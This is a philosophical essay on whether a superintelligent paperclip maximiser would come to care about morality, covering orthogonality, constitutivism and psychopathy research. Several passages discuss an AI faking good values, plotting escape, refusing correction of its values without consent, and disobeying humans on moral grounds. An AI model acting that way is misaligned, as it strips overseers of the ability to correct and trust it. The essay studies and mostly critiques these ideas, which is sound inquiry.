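Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays is a test case for that separation, since Bostrom thinks the man could still be excellent at choosing means. Petersen answers with Hortense, a character invented by Sharon Street. Hortense has the same indifference, and she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, and she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel.

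If Hortense is good at getting what she wants, she has to prevent this. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember the whole plan, so it has to work even if she uses that knowledge to resist. Street notes that she might instead pay for the anaesthetic to avoid the fuss, in which case she would behave like everyone else.

Petersen thinks Hortense fails Bostrom's own standard of goal-content integrity, because her final goals seem to change twice a week. She treats the Hortense of Tuesday as an enemy, and it is hard even to see the two as one person.

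Street, who set out to defend indifference to future Tuesdays, also describes a creature for whom it would be coherent. Every Tuesday this creature changes so that, for the whole day, it feels pain but is no more distressed by it than the Buddha would be. It won't resist on Tuesday, so it doesn't need thugs to force it. Petersen agrees that this creature is coherent, and says its real aim is the ordinary one of avoiding distress.

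Hortense and the Russian nobleman each want things at one time that conflict with what they want at another, but the paperclip maker does not. Hortense's case supports the view that a very capable agent's goals will fit together over time, but it doesn't show what those goals are or whether the agent cares about other people.

### From later selves to other people

Petersen tries to extend the argument to other people by considering software agents. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, thought the distinction between people was fundamental because I am later compensated for what I give up for my future self, but not for what I give up for you. This reasoning assumes a clear fact about which future person is me. If engineers duplicate a program, there may be no fact about which copy is the original. Bostrom suggests that survival for such agents might consist largely in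 the continuation of a goal, which he calls a "teleological thread".

Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips would see no real difference between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. Its designers directed it towards their goal just as it directs its successors towards its own, so their intentions are at least highly relevant to what its goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss, the machine would see that no sharp boundary separates her goals from those of other humans. It would end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

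The step from successors back to predecessors is the weakest part of the argument, and Petersen identifies it as his own addition to Bostrom's premises. A machine wants its successors to share its goal because it has that goal. This gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals where they differ from its own. Evolution gave us many of our desires because they led to reproduction, but someone who learns this and keeps using contraception has not misunderstood what she wants.

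Petersen could reply that the machine, unlike her, is still working out what it wants. But then it needs some test for getting its goal right, and he admits that how we could specify one in detail is a mystery. If the test does not include the designers' intentions, the machine has no obvious reason to consult them. It could settle on a coherent goal in which staples do not count, tiny clips do, and nobody ever needs to use the clips.

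The argument also does not cover goals simple enough to write down. Programmers might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size. Petersen says that if maximising the number of such paperclips were enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Intelligence that includes reflection

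Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, which includes reflecting on goals. But the second premise holds only for intelligence in Bostrom's narrower sense, which they call instrumental.

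Existing Go programs play far better than any human, but they are not dangerous, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the game and notice, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. An adult playing chess with a small child also looks beyond the game when she realises that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that can think "I cannot win if I am turned off" could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

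Häggström replies that the program could think all of these thoughts, but thinking about a claim is different from accepting it. The more intelligent you are, the less likely you are to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program should accept that killing all humans has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, so an intelligent program will reject it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can accept the claim and say that it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments.

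Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal does not give a machine a motive to change it. One objection is that humans often change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives that we never revise, such as those for food and oxygen. This seems wrong, because a banker who enters a monastery has changed more than how he satisfies those drives. Dung also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, which does not happen in humans. That is more plausible, but it depends on how developers build the machine and does not follow from what intelligence is.

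The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a similar objection to Häggström, asking why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if every change of goal shows that the earlier goal was not final, then it is true by definition that machines keep their final goals. We would still need to know how many machines will have open-ended goals of this kind.

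Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees that it should have different goals but lacks the motivation to change. They say that it might lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it would then be a threat. But the machine to worry about is the paperclip maker, which lacks only moral motivation and still has plenty of motivation to make paperclips.

Wright and Sparks (2023) go further in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, saying that a machine that does not do what it has good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine". Refusing to call the paperclip maker intelligent would not make it less dangerous. Their more useful practical proposal is that machines should work out which ends are good and respond to the reasons to pursue them, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to try to find out what humans want. But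 if designers have to build in this responsiveness to reasons, it does not come automatically with intelligence.

### Whether a rational mind would drop strange preferences

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, uses Parfit's example more directly. It argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start caring about pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, on this view, a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The post adds that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker is no reason to expect a superintelligence to be one. We can also imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which she thinks is false, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to make that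 mistake.

The argument depends on moral realism, which the post's author considers about 85% likely, and the objections leave the author about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis. But Parfit's example provides less support than it seems to. If indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational because it sets a person against herself, as it does with Hortense, then a steady desire for paperclips is not irrational in that way. If the indifference is irrational simply because Tuesdays are not special, then the example already assumes that some preferences are mistaken in themselves. A follower of Hume would deny this about both Tuesdays and paperclips. The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness, because valuing paperclips would not lead a superintelligence to make false predictions, as denying evolution would.

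### Choosing to keep a conscience

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers a machine that already has good dispositions, perhaps absorbed from human writing or acquired through further training. A superintelligence that controlled its own servers could delete these dispositions. To explain why it might not, she imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies and perhaps make us enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if someone offered them a reward and they were certain to face no consequences.

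Sekatskaya thinks that a machine could freely make the same choice if it were a genuine agent with a stable character and identified wholeheartedly with its values rather than seeing them as constraints. It would also need rights, including protection against anyone altering it without its consent. Otherwise, she argues, it would have an incentive to fake good values and plot its escape.

This explains well how good motivation might last. But people refuse the pill because of what they care about now, and a paperclip maker would refuse a compassion pill for the same reason. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect understanding to produce compassion in a machine that lacked it. The rights could also be dangerous, because if developers had made a subtle mistake in the machine's values, they would need its consent to correct them, and it would judge the correction by those mistaken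 values.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goals moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects. The goals could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one point if there is one true morality that motivates every mind that discovers it. There might also be a moderate number of points where they could settle. Developers would then not have to specify good values perfectly, but they would have to start the machine close enough to them for reflection to lead it there.

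### Correct values may not favour humans

Even if understanding leads to good motivation, the result might be bad for us. *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant, and it calls the assumption that correct values would be friendly to us "illicitly anthropocentric". It also argues that a machine could reliably look after us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals and feel distress, and that this understanding would make it the kind of rational agent whose values, on Kant's view, converge. Trying to build a friendly machine might therefore produce one that eventually concludes that we do not matter.

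Several of the philosophers who connect intelligence with morality accept that this could happen. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and say that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Sekatskaya says that if an AI found that our values contradicted objective values, it would be morally obliged to disobey us. Petersen's machine would have to reconcile the goals of all creatures, and humans are a small minority of them.

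Railton admits he is speculating, but thinks humans would be more valuable to a superintelligence as cooperation partners "than as peons or fodder". That would protect us only as long as it could gain from working with us.

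## Whether an agent can break the standards that make it an agent

If the norms of agency follow from what agency is, it is unclear how to describe something that breaks them. According to *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends* (Bachman 2018), anyone who fails to comply with a constitutive principle of an activity thereby fails to engage in that activity. If you move your knights like bishops, you are not playing chess. Suppose agency works the same way, and its norms condemn melting down an occupied bridge to make paperclips. Then a machine that melts one down fails to be an agent at all, rather than being a bad one.

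This creates a dilemma for constitutivists. If an agent can violate the standards and remain an agent, then being an agent does not guarantee compliance, and a superintelligence could be an agent and still melt down the bridge. If nothing can violate the standards and remain an agent, then every agent complies, but only because we no longer count violators as agents. The bridge melts either way. (Internalists make a similar move when they say that an unmoved machine's moral judgement was never sincere.)

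### Why a norm must leave room for error

Korsgaard wants violators to count as agents, partly because a standard that nobody could violate would not be a norm. If a piece of fruit fell faster than the accepted formula for gravity allows, the formula would be wrong, but someone who drives on the left along Route 66 does not refute American traffic law. In *The Error Condition*, Fix uses these examples to introduce the requirement that a principle is a norm for my action only if I can err with respect to it. He pairs it with the more familiar requirement that "ought implies can", on which a principle is a norm for my action only if I can follow it.

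"Can err" is ambiguous. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three readings.

- **Logical:** some kind of action would violate the principle, whether or not this agent could perform it.
- **Weak:** the agent could perform such an action, and it doesn't matter why. It is enough that she might miss her train because she misread the timetable.
- **Strong:** the agent could make a genuinely practical error, one that does not come from a mistake in her beliefs or reasoning about the facts. She knows when the train leaves, has decided to catch it, and stays in bed.

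A machine might always do what it believes will best achieve its ends, and so go wrong only when its beliefs are false. The norm of taking the means to one's ends can bind this machine on the weak reading, but not on the strong one, because the machine cannot make a practical error. On the strong reading, its efficiency is just a fact about how it behaves, and engineers could free a machine from the norm by making it unable to violate that norm.

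Korsgaard's remarks suggest the strong reading. Fix quotes her as saying that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". Lavin thinks a constitutivist cannot accept the strong reading, because constitutivists hold that the capacity to act is partly the capacity to follow certain principles. If it were also the capacity to violate them, nothing in the nature of agency would favour following them. Lavin therefore retreats to the logical reading.

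Fix replies that the trouble comes from treating error as something an agent does. Anyone who can walk can also trip, but tripping is not a second skill that we learn alongside walking. It is something that can happen to us because we can walk. Gilbert Ryle made the same point about spelling and misspelling. So the capacity to act can be a capacity to comply with the standards of agency and still leave us liable to break them. Some of these errors are practical in Lavin's sense. In an example from J. L. Austin, a soldier hears "Right turn", knows his right from his left, is not distracted, and still turns left.

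Fix holds that even a perfect human agent could fail, because nobody controls the whole world. You might build a sandcastle flawlessly, further back than the sea has ever reached, and still lose it to a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano. A superintelligence would presumably foresee more waves than we do, but not all of them. However, Fix also says that only organisms have capacities in his sense. Taken literally, this would mean that no computer could be an agent, whatever it did, though his explanation of error does not seem to need the restriction.

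Fix explains how someone can break a constitutive standard and still be an agent, but tripping is a poor model for the paperclip maker, which deliberately carries on after writing a chapter on why it should stop. Fix defers the question of deliberate violation. He does distinguish a doctor who kills through lack of skill from one who uses her skill to kill maliciously, and he calls the second doctor's capacity perverted rather than incomplete. The paperclip maker resembles the second doctor. But we can call her use of medicine a perversion because we already know that medicine is for healing. To say the same of the paperclip maker, we would have to know that agency has a purpose and that killing people on bridges goes against it. Nobody has successfully derived respect for persons from the nature of agency.

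The principle that "ought implies can" causes a further difficulty. Suppose the machine's design makes it unable to do anything for a person's sake. It can switch off its furnace, but only when that will lead to more paperclips. If respect for persons requires only certain outward behaviour, the machine can comply, so the norm can bind it. But if the norm requires acting *out of* respect, the machine cannot comply, and its single-mindedness exempts it from the norm.

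### Ways of being badly governed

Korsgaard explains bad action as defective action. On her view, as Pauer-Studer describes it, bad actions fail to unify their agent as good ones do, but unity "admits of degrees", so someone who acts badly is still acting. Korsgaard takes her examples from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city. A city with an unjust constitution still has a government and can sign treaties and go to war. Similarly, a person can live by the wrong law. Plato's timocratic soul follows a principle of honour, the oligarchic soul follows one of prudence, the democratic soul does whatever it feels like doing, and the tyrannical soul is ruled by a single obsession.

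The paperclip maker looks like Plato's tyrannical man because a single obsession rules it, but it cares about nothing else that the obsession would have to suppress. Plato thought the tyrannical man was the most wretched of all and the least able to do what he really wanted. He was describing a human being, whose obsession has to suppress everything else he cares about.

Pauer-Studer objects that even human wrongdoers often fail to fit the theory, because they may reflect carefully on their ends, plan how to achieve them, and be as unified as anyone else. Rose-Barry also argues in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2017) that Korsgaard cannot adequately account for evil. G. A. Cohen gives the example of an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso steps back from his impulses and resists those that the code forbids, just as Korsgaard says an agent does.

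Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligations to his code are real. She thought that if he reflected far enough he would come to value his own humanity and give the code up, though this "depends on how much of the light of reflection is on". A superintelligence could presumably reflect fully, but this would help only if reflection leads where Korsgaard thinks it does, and the paperclip maker, like the coherent Caligula, need not value its own humanity in order to value its goal. Pauer-Studer objects instead that the authority of morality should not depend on how far a particular Mafioso happens to think.

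She also argues that Korsgaard's explanation of bad people undermines her derivation of morality. The derivation equates governing yourself with governing yourself by the categorical imperative, but in Korsgaard's explanation, bad people govern themselves by some other law. Korsgaard could reply that the Mafioso's code is universal, so he satisfies the categorical imperative and violates only the moral law, but the moral law would still need a derivation.

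### Breaking a rule and giving up the game

Pauer-Studer's own solution distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive ones. Regulative rules guide people taking part in a practice, who can break one and still be taking part. Constitutive rules make up the practice, and nobody can reject them outright and still take part. The same rule can be both. For example, if you move a pawn sideways by mistake, your opponent corrects you and the game goes on. If you keep doing it, she will eventually conclude that you have stopped playing chess.

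Pauer-Studer applies this to morality. Someone who tells a self-serving lie breaks a regulative rule but is still a moral agent. Someone who rejects the idea of acting on principles others could accept has given up the practice of morality and may lose his identity as a *moral* agent. But he is still an agent, because Pauer-Studer takes the categorical imperative to be constitutive of morality, not of agency.

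This account handles bad action much better than Korsgaard's does. It also means that the paperclip maker can be a complete agent that has never taken part in morality, like someone who picks up chess pieces for the wood. Pauer-Studer accepts that agency alone does not commit anyone to morality, but she offers a reason to take part. Other people's actions affect me, and unless we all accept principles of mutual respect, I am at the mercy of their arbitrary wills. She says this consideration brings "socially vulnerable agents" to accept the moral law.

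A superintelligence might not be socially vulnerable. While people could still switch it off, it would have some reason to want rules that protect everyone, but it could lose that reason once nobody could threaten it. Pauer-Studer insists that this reason is more than prudential because it concerns an agent's dignity as well as its safety. But a machine that wants only paperclips need not mind being treated as an instrument if its user wants paperclips too.

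### Whether poor unity would make a machine weaker

If bad agents are poorly unified, and poorly unified agents are bad at getting what they want, then a very capable machine could not be a very bad agent. We can test this by comparing two machines.

One is the familiar paperclip maker, whose plans are so consistent that it never undoes its earlier work. It could be poorly unified only in lacking the further unity that Korsgaard thinks the moral law provides, and nothing suggests that this lack would make it produce fewer paperclips.

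The other machine alternates between two goals. On odd days it wants paperclips and melts down bridges to make them, and on even days it wants bridges and melts down the paperclips to rebuild them. After a year it has used a vast amount of energy and has roughly what it started with. This machine is poorly unified, and that clearly reduces its power.

But a superintelligence could easily notice this waste. It could give half the steel to each goal and stop undoing its own work. That would make it more unified and effective, but it wouldn't make it care about the people on the bridges. The pressure to be coherent only pushes a machine to reconcile the goals it already has.

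Some conflicts do no harm even if the machine never resolves them. In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler (2019) imagines someone who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are circular, but he also prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three, so whenever bolognese is available he cooks it, and the circle doesn't affect his choice. Similarly, a machine might have confused preferences about staples and pins that never matter because it always prefers paperclips. Even if unresolved conflicts wasted nine-tenths of a machine's effort, it might still be more powerful than we are.

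Giving the paperclip maker a weak conscience would also make it more divided. If it cared a little about the people on the bridge and melted the bridge down anyway, it would act against something it wanted. The original machine has no such conflict, so a machine can have the kind of unity that makes it powerful without following the moral law.

### The shmagent

Constitutivists could instead deny that the paperclip maker is an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) describes the general constitutivist view as holding that a systematic failure to be guided by the norms amounts to a loss of agency. David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone might not mind losing it. He imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the constitutive aims. When told that it cannot count as an agent without trying to unify itself, the shmagent replies, "I am perfectly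 happy being a shmagent".

Enoch's point depends on comparing agency to a game. The rules of chess don't give you a reason to play, so any reason you have comes from outside chess. Likewise, Enoch thinks, the standards of agency would have authority only over those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason would have to come from outside agency. Constitutivists would then have left at least one reason unexplained.

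Velleman and Ferrero reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero argues that agency has the "largest jurisdiction", because playing chess, giving up chess and deciding whether to play are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. You can stop playing chess while you consider whether it is worth playing, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Someone who deliberates about suicide might decide to end her agency, but she uses it to make that decision and would have to use it to carry the decision out. So when the shmagent argues that the norms of agency have no hold on it, it is already exercising agency.

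Enoch replied in a later paper, which Leffler discusses, that moving from "you inescapably do this" to "you should do this" is no better than moving from "you actually do this" to "you should do this". He also said that the shmagent represents a problem for constitutivists, not a person with a position to defend, so catching the sceptic in a contradiction does not solve it. Ferrero answers the first point by saying that inescapability only blocks the demand for a reason from outside agency, and that something else must explain the norms' authority. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), argues that constitutivists never had to meet this demand, because the nature of agency might give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

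These are good replies to the worry that constitutivism is incoherent, but they are less useful against a worry about a machine. Ferrero grants that there can be things utterly indifferent to agency, and claims only that they cannot sincerely take part in an argument about whether to be an agent. A machine can melt down a bridge without taking part in any argument.

The machine that wrote the treatise is a harder case, because it appears to give reasons and answer objections. If it does so sincerely, Ferrero should count it as an agent, bound by whatever norms follow from agency. Evan Tiffany objects that the agency nobody can escape is too minimal to support demanding norms. Leffler thinks this begs the question, because constitutivists typically claim that all agency involves more than this minimum. But constitutivists have to show that it does, and someone can write an argument without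 any sign of respecting her readers.

### Martians with reasons

Leffler thinks the inescapability reply succeeds against the original shmagent, so he invents better shmagents. His Martians are intelligent and knowledgeable, and they act on ordinary pairs of beliefs and desires. The categorical imperative has no part in their psychology. If Korsgaard is right about agency, Martians are not agents. Yet a Martian can notice facts that favour one course of action over another, weigh them, and conclude what to do. It can also ask whether it should become an agent, and because it was never one, it doesn't rely on agency to ask.

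A constitutivist could say that Martians do not really have reasons, or that they have reasons of some other kind. Leffler replies that we can imagine Martians so sophisticated that it seems arbitrary to explain their reasons differently from ours. If constitutivists can explain only the reasons of creatures built in a particular way, they have probably not found out what reasons are.

The paperclip maker is very nearly a Martian, so this objection matters more here than in most discussions of constitutivism. But it does not give the machine a reason to stop. What a Martian weighs seems to matter to it because of what it wants, and the paperclip maker wants paperclips. Leffler's argument makes it harder to claim that the machine merely moves and does not act, but the machine can still treat the people on the bridge as irrelevant.

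Smith's more recent view avoids the problem raised by the Martians. He thinks an agent's reasons depend on what a perfectly functioning version of that agent would want, so it doesn't matter whether the actual agent meets the standard. Leffler asks why anyone should defer to a perfect adviser rather than a slightly worse, "shmideal" one. A knife doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to cut bread, and a shmideal adviser might likewise be good enough. Smith could reply that we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating well. But we would still need to know how good the deliberation has to be, and Leffler doubts that we can learn this from the nature of agency.

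Leffler is not opposed to constitutivism in general. In his thesis, *The Constitution of Constitutivism* (2019), he argues that even a Humean account of agency gives everyone reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents. He grounds these reasons in the desires of idealised agents, so the paperclip maker could have a reason to cooperate with us even if it has no actual desire to.

### An argument that optimisers cannot be agents

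*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, February 2026) argues that one class of AI systems does not qualify as agents. It says that anything norms can govern must meet two conditions.

- **Incommensurability:** it treats some boundaries as absolute, and will not trade them away for a large enough gain elsewhere.
- **Apophatic responsiveness:** when something threatens one of these boundaries, an alarm halts whatever the system is doing. The alarm has to work without inference, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong cannot rely on the same reasoning to detect the fault.

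Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its main program hangs, without detecting the cause.

Sarma argues that a pure optimiser cannot meet either condition. Suppose that accuracy adds 100 points to a system's score and pleasing the user normally adds 10. The system will usually be accurate, but if it can give up accuracy to gain 101 points for pleasing the user, it will. A larger penalty for inaccuracy only raises the number of points needed to outweigh it. The system also cannot halt on the grounds that going on would be wrong, since halting is just another option with a score. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument, not a deficient agent, and writes that "You cannot scale your way out of argmax" (the operation of choosing whatever scores highest), meaning that more computing power will not change this.

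The argument covers only systems in which maximising some objective determines every step. Sarma thinks this includes language models trained with human feedback, because the training compresses accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score. But developers use that score to train the model, and the finished model need not calculate a score for each answer it generates. Sarma draws the same distinction between how a system was produced and how it works when discussing humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but it gave us mechanisms that work by their own logic, so we are not reproduction-maximisers. If that is enough to exempt humans from the argument, training by reward does not by itself show that a language model is a pure optimiser, and one would have to examine the model's internal workings to find out.

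The two conditions are also questionable as an account of agency. The alarm is supposed to work without deliberation, and Sarma illustrates it with a hand pulling back from a hot stove. Korsgaard would hardly call that an action, because for her an agent has to step back from an impulse and endorse it. People also respond to many norms by deliberating, as when a judge chooses a fair sentence.

A machine could also have this architecture and be just as dangerous. Suppose engineers gave the paperclip maker one absolute boundary, that its stock of paperclips must never fall, and an alarm that stopped any process threatening this boundary. The machine would refuse to give up a single clip to save a city, whatever it might gain in return. If Sarma replied that this is not a *normative* boundary, then the architecture alone would not make the machine responsive to norms, and somebody would still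 have to choose the right boundaries.

If Sarma is right about pure optimisers, a superintelligent one would never be responsive to the norms in its treatise, however well it explained them. Sarma would call the treatise "Mimetic Instrumentality", in which a machine shows the outward signs of commitment to a norm without being committed to it. Making the machine more capable would only make the imitation more convincing. People would have to treat everything it told them as a hypothesis to check, and they would bear all the responsibility for what it did. Checking everything is demanding even with today's systems, because people under time pressure tend to stop checking properly. It would be much harder with a superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could follow.

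Concluding that the machine is not an agent would not make it any less powerful. On Sarma's account, the features that stop it from being an agent also make it so good at getting results. Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build something different by combining an optimiser with a part that can really stop it.

### Criticism and prediction

If constitutivists say that the paperclip maker is not an agent, they cannot call it a defective agent, just as we cannot call a heap of bricks a badly built house. They could still say that it was dangerous, or that its builders had acted terribly, but not that it was failing by its own standards. To criticise the machine as an agent, they have to accept that an agent can violate the standards of agency. If they can also show that respect for persons is among those standards, they can say that the machine is doing badly something that it cannot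 help trying to do.

A surveyor who finds a hole in the roof can call the house defective and predict that the floor will get wet when it rains. Some standards of agency likewise support both criticism and prediction. If a machine keeps undoing its own work, we can criticise it as an agent and predict that it will make fewer paperclips. But if its only defect is that it disregards other people, we cannot infer that its plans will fail or that it will ever abandon them. To predict whether the machine will spare the bridge, we would need to know whether the people on the bridge affect its choices.

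## What human cases show

The paperclip maker is hypothetical, but some people seem to know what a norm requires and not care. To refute strong internalism, externalists need a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something and has no motivation to do it. To refute the conditional version, they also need her practical reasoning to be in good order, because conditional internalists already accept that irrational people can be unmoved. Researchers have looked for such a person among prisoners, hospital patients and academic philosophers. Most of their evidence concerns moral norms, although some of it bears on norms of agency too.

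### Psychopaths and the rules

Psychologists describe psychopaths as superficially charming, dishonest and impulsive, with little guilt or empathy. In 1995 James Blair gave a small group of incarcerated psychopaths a task designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2013) explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopaths did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of rule, and Blair thought this was because they lack empathy. On this account, a psychopath sees no more reason to avoid hurting someone than to avoid parking on a double yellow line. Internalists can welcome this result, because if psychopaths have not grasped moral norms, they do not show that someone can make a moral judgement without being moved by it.

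But the psychopaths mistakenly tended to say that nobody could waive any of the rules, including the conventional ones. If they thought moral rules were mere conventions, they should have said that hurting people is fine when someone in authority permits it. Blair suggested that they hoped for early release and wanted to look reformed. If he was right, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed.

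Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, so nobody could look better by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. Levy objects that the new instructions made offenders work out what most people would think, not what they thought themselves. He adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their scores, and that offenders with stronger emotional symptoms of psychopathy did worse.

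If intelligence can make up for a lack of conviction on this test, a superintelligence would get every item right whether or not it sincerely judged anything to be wrong. An internalist can doubt that the treatise is sincere for the same reason.

### "Know right from wrong but don't care"

The slogan about the genie has a close counterpart in psychology, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). The study compared 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. The men answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more readily than harm that required physical contact, with no significant differences between them. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal.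 In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

Cima and colleagues' study is weaker than its title suggests. Fourteen psychopaths are too few to show that psychopaths judge as other people do. In 4 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths approved of it more often than the other groups, by 20 to 40%. The researchers also asked participants "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be wrong, and they did not measure whether the men cared about their answers. They inferred indifference from the psychopaths' flat emotions and crimes, but the non-psychopathic offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences.

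Later work separated two questions that Cima and colleagues did not, namely how people judge an action and whether they would choose it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, studied about a hundred French students and found that those with more psychopathic traits would choose differently, although their judgements were normal. This is closer to what externalists need, but it does not show that the students' judgements had no influence on them at all.

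Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. In the unpublished studies the correlation was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis is good evidence against the old idea that psychopaths have no grasp of morality. However, only about a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings, so it mostly compares ordinary people with more and fewer psychopathic traits. It also counts willingness to kill one person to save several as a sign of deficient judgement, though many philosophers think killing the one is the right choice.

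Marshall and colleagues say the simplest explanation may be that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it, though they also consider other explanations. Perhaps psychopaths understand some wrongs better than others. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening someone but barely affected their judgements about injuring someone. They argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and can miss this difference.

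Some psychopaths may also know the accepted rules and disagree with them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which American online workers said either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their personal judgements and their judgements of what society accepts. A man who knows that society condemns an act, but sees nothing wrong with it himself, is not an example of someone whose own judgement fails to move him. Levy expects many psychopaths to be like this man. He predicts that they would deny that certain norms bind them if they had no reason to make a good impression.

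### Whether psychopaths reason well

Even if some psychopaths sincerely judge that they ought not to hurt people and are completely unmoved, conditional internalists can still ask whether these psychopaths are rational. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so philosophers who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' immorality as well as those who base it on emotion can. Levy adds that psychopaths have trouble with "mental time travel", or projecting themselves into their own past and future.

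Korsgaard compared disregard for other people to disregard for one's own future self, and psychopaths seem to show some of both, which constitutivists might find encouraging. If indifference to others usually came from a general weakness in practical reasoning, more capable agents might tend to be less indifferent. But the two problems might occur together in humans only because they depend on the same parts of the brain, and the paperclip maker's indifference to people does not come from poor planning.

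The diagnosis itself is also controversial. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, criticises the science behind it and argues that courts have misused it. If the label covers people with quite different problems, there may be no single answer to whether psychopaths know right from wrong.

### Injuries to the frontal lobes

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, often remain intelligent and can say what one ought to do, but they make poor decisions in many parts of their lives. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, calls such patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism, because they have normal moral beliefs and no inclination to act on them. Roskies argues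 that internalists must either accept that these patients refute their view or weaken the view until it is no longer interesting.

Michael Cholbi replied that the patients do not have moral beliefs. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) answered that Cholbi cannot explain their behavior without attributing such beliefs to them. Experiments partly support her. Cima and colleagues report that these patients judge most moral dilemmas as other people do, but are more willing to approve of harming someone in person for a large benefit to others.

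An internalist has a better reply than Cholbi's. Researchers usually ask the patients about imaginary situations, and someone can answer "He should return the money" correctly without thinking "I ought to return this money now". A counterexample to internalism would be a patient who makes the second kind of judgement and has no motivation to act on it. It is also hard to show that a patient who does the wrong thing had no motivation to do the right thing, since he may have had some but acted on a stronger impulse.

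Conditional internalists can answer this case even more easily, because these patients mismanage their own money, jobs and relationships, so their practical reasoning is not in good order. They are more relevant to norms of agency than psychopaths are, because they often fail to do what their own ends require. But the same failure makes them a poor model for the paperclip maker, which would be far less dangerous if it worked out the best way to make paperclips and then didn't do it.

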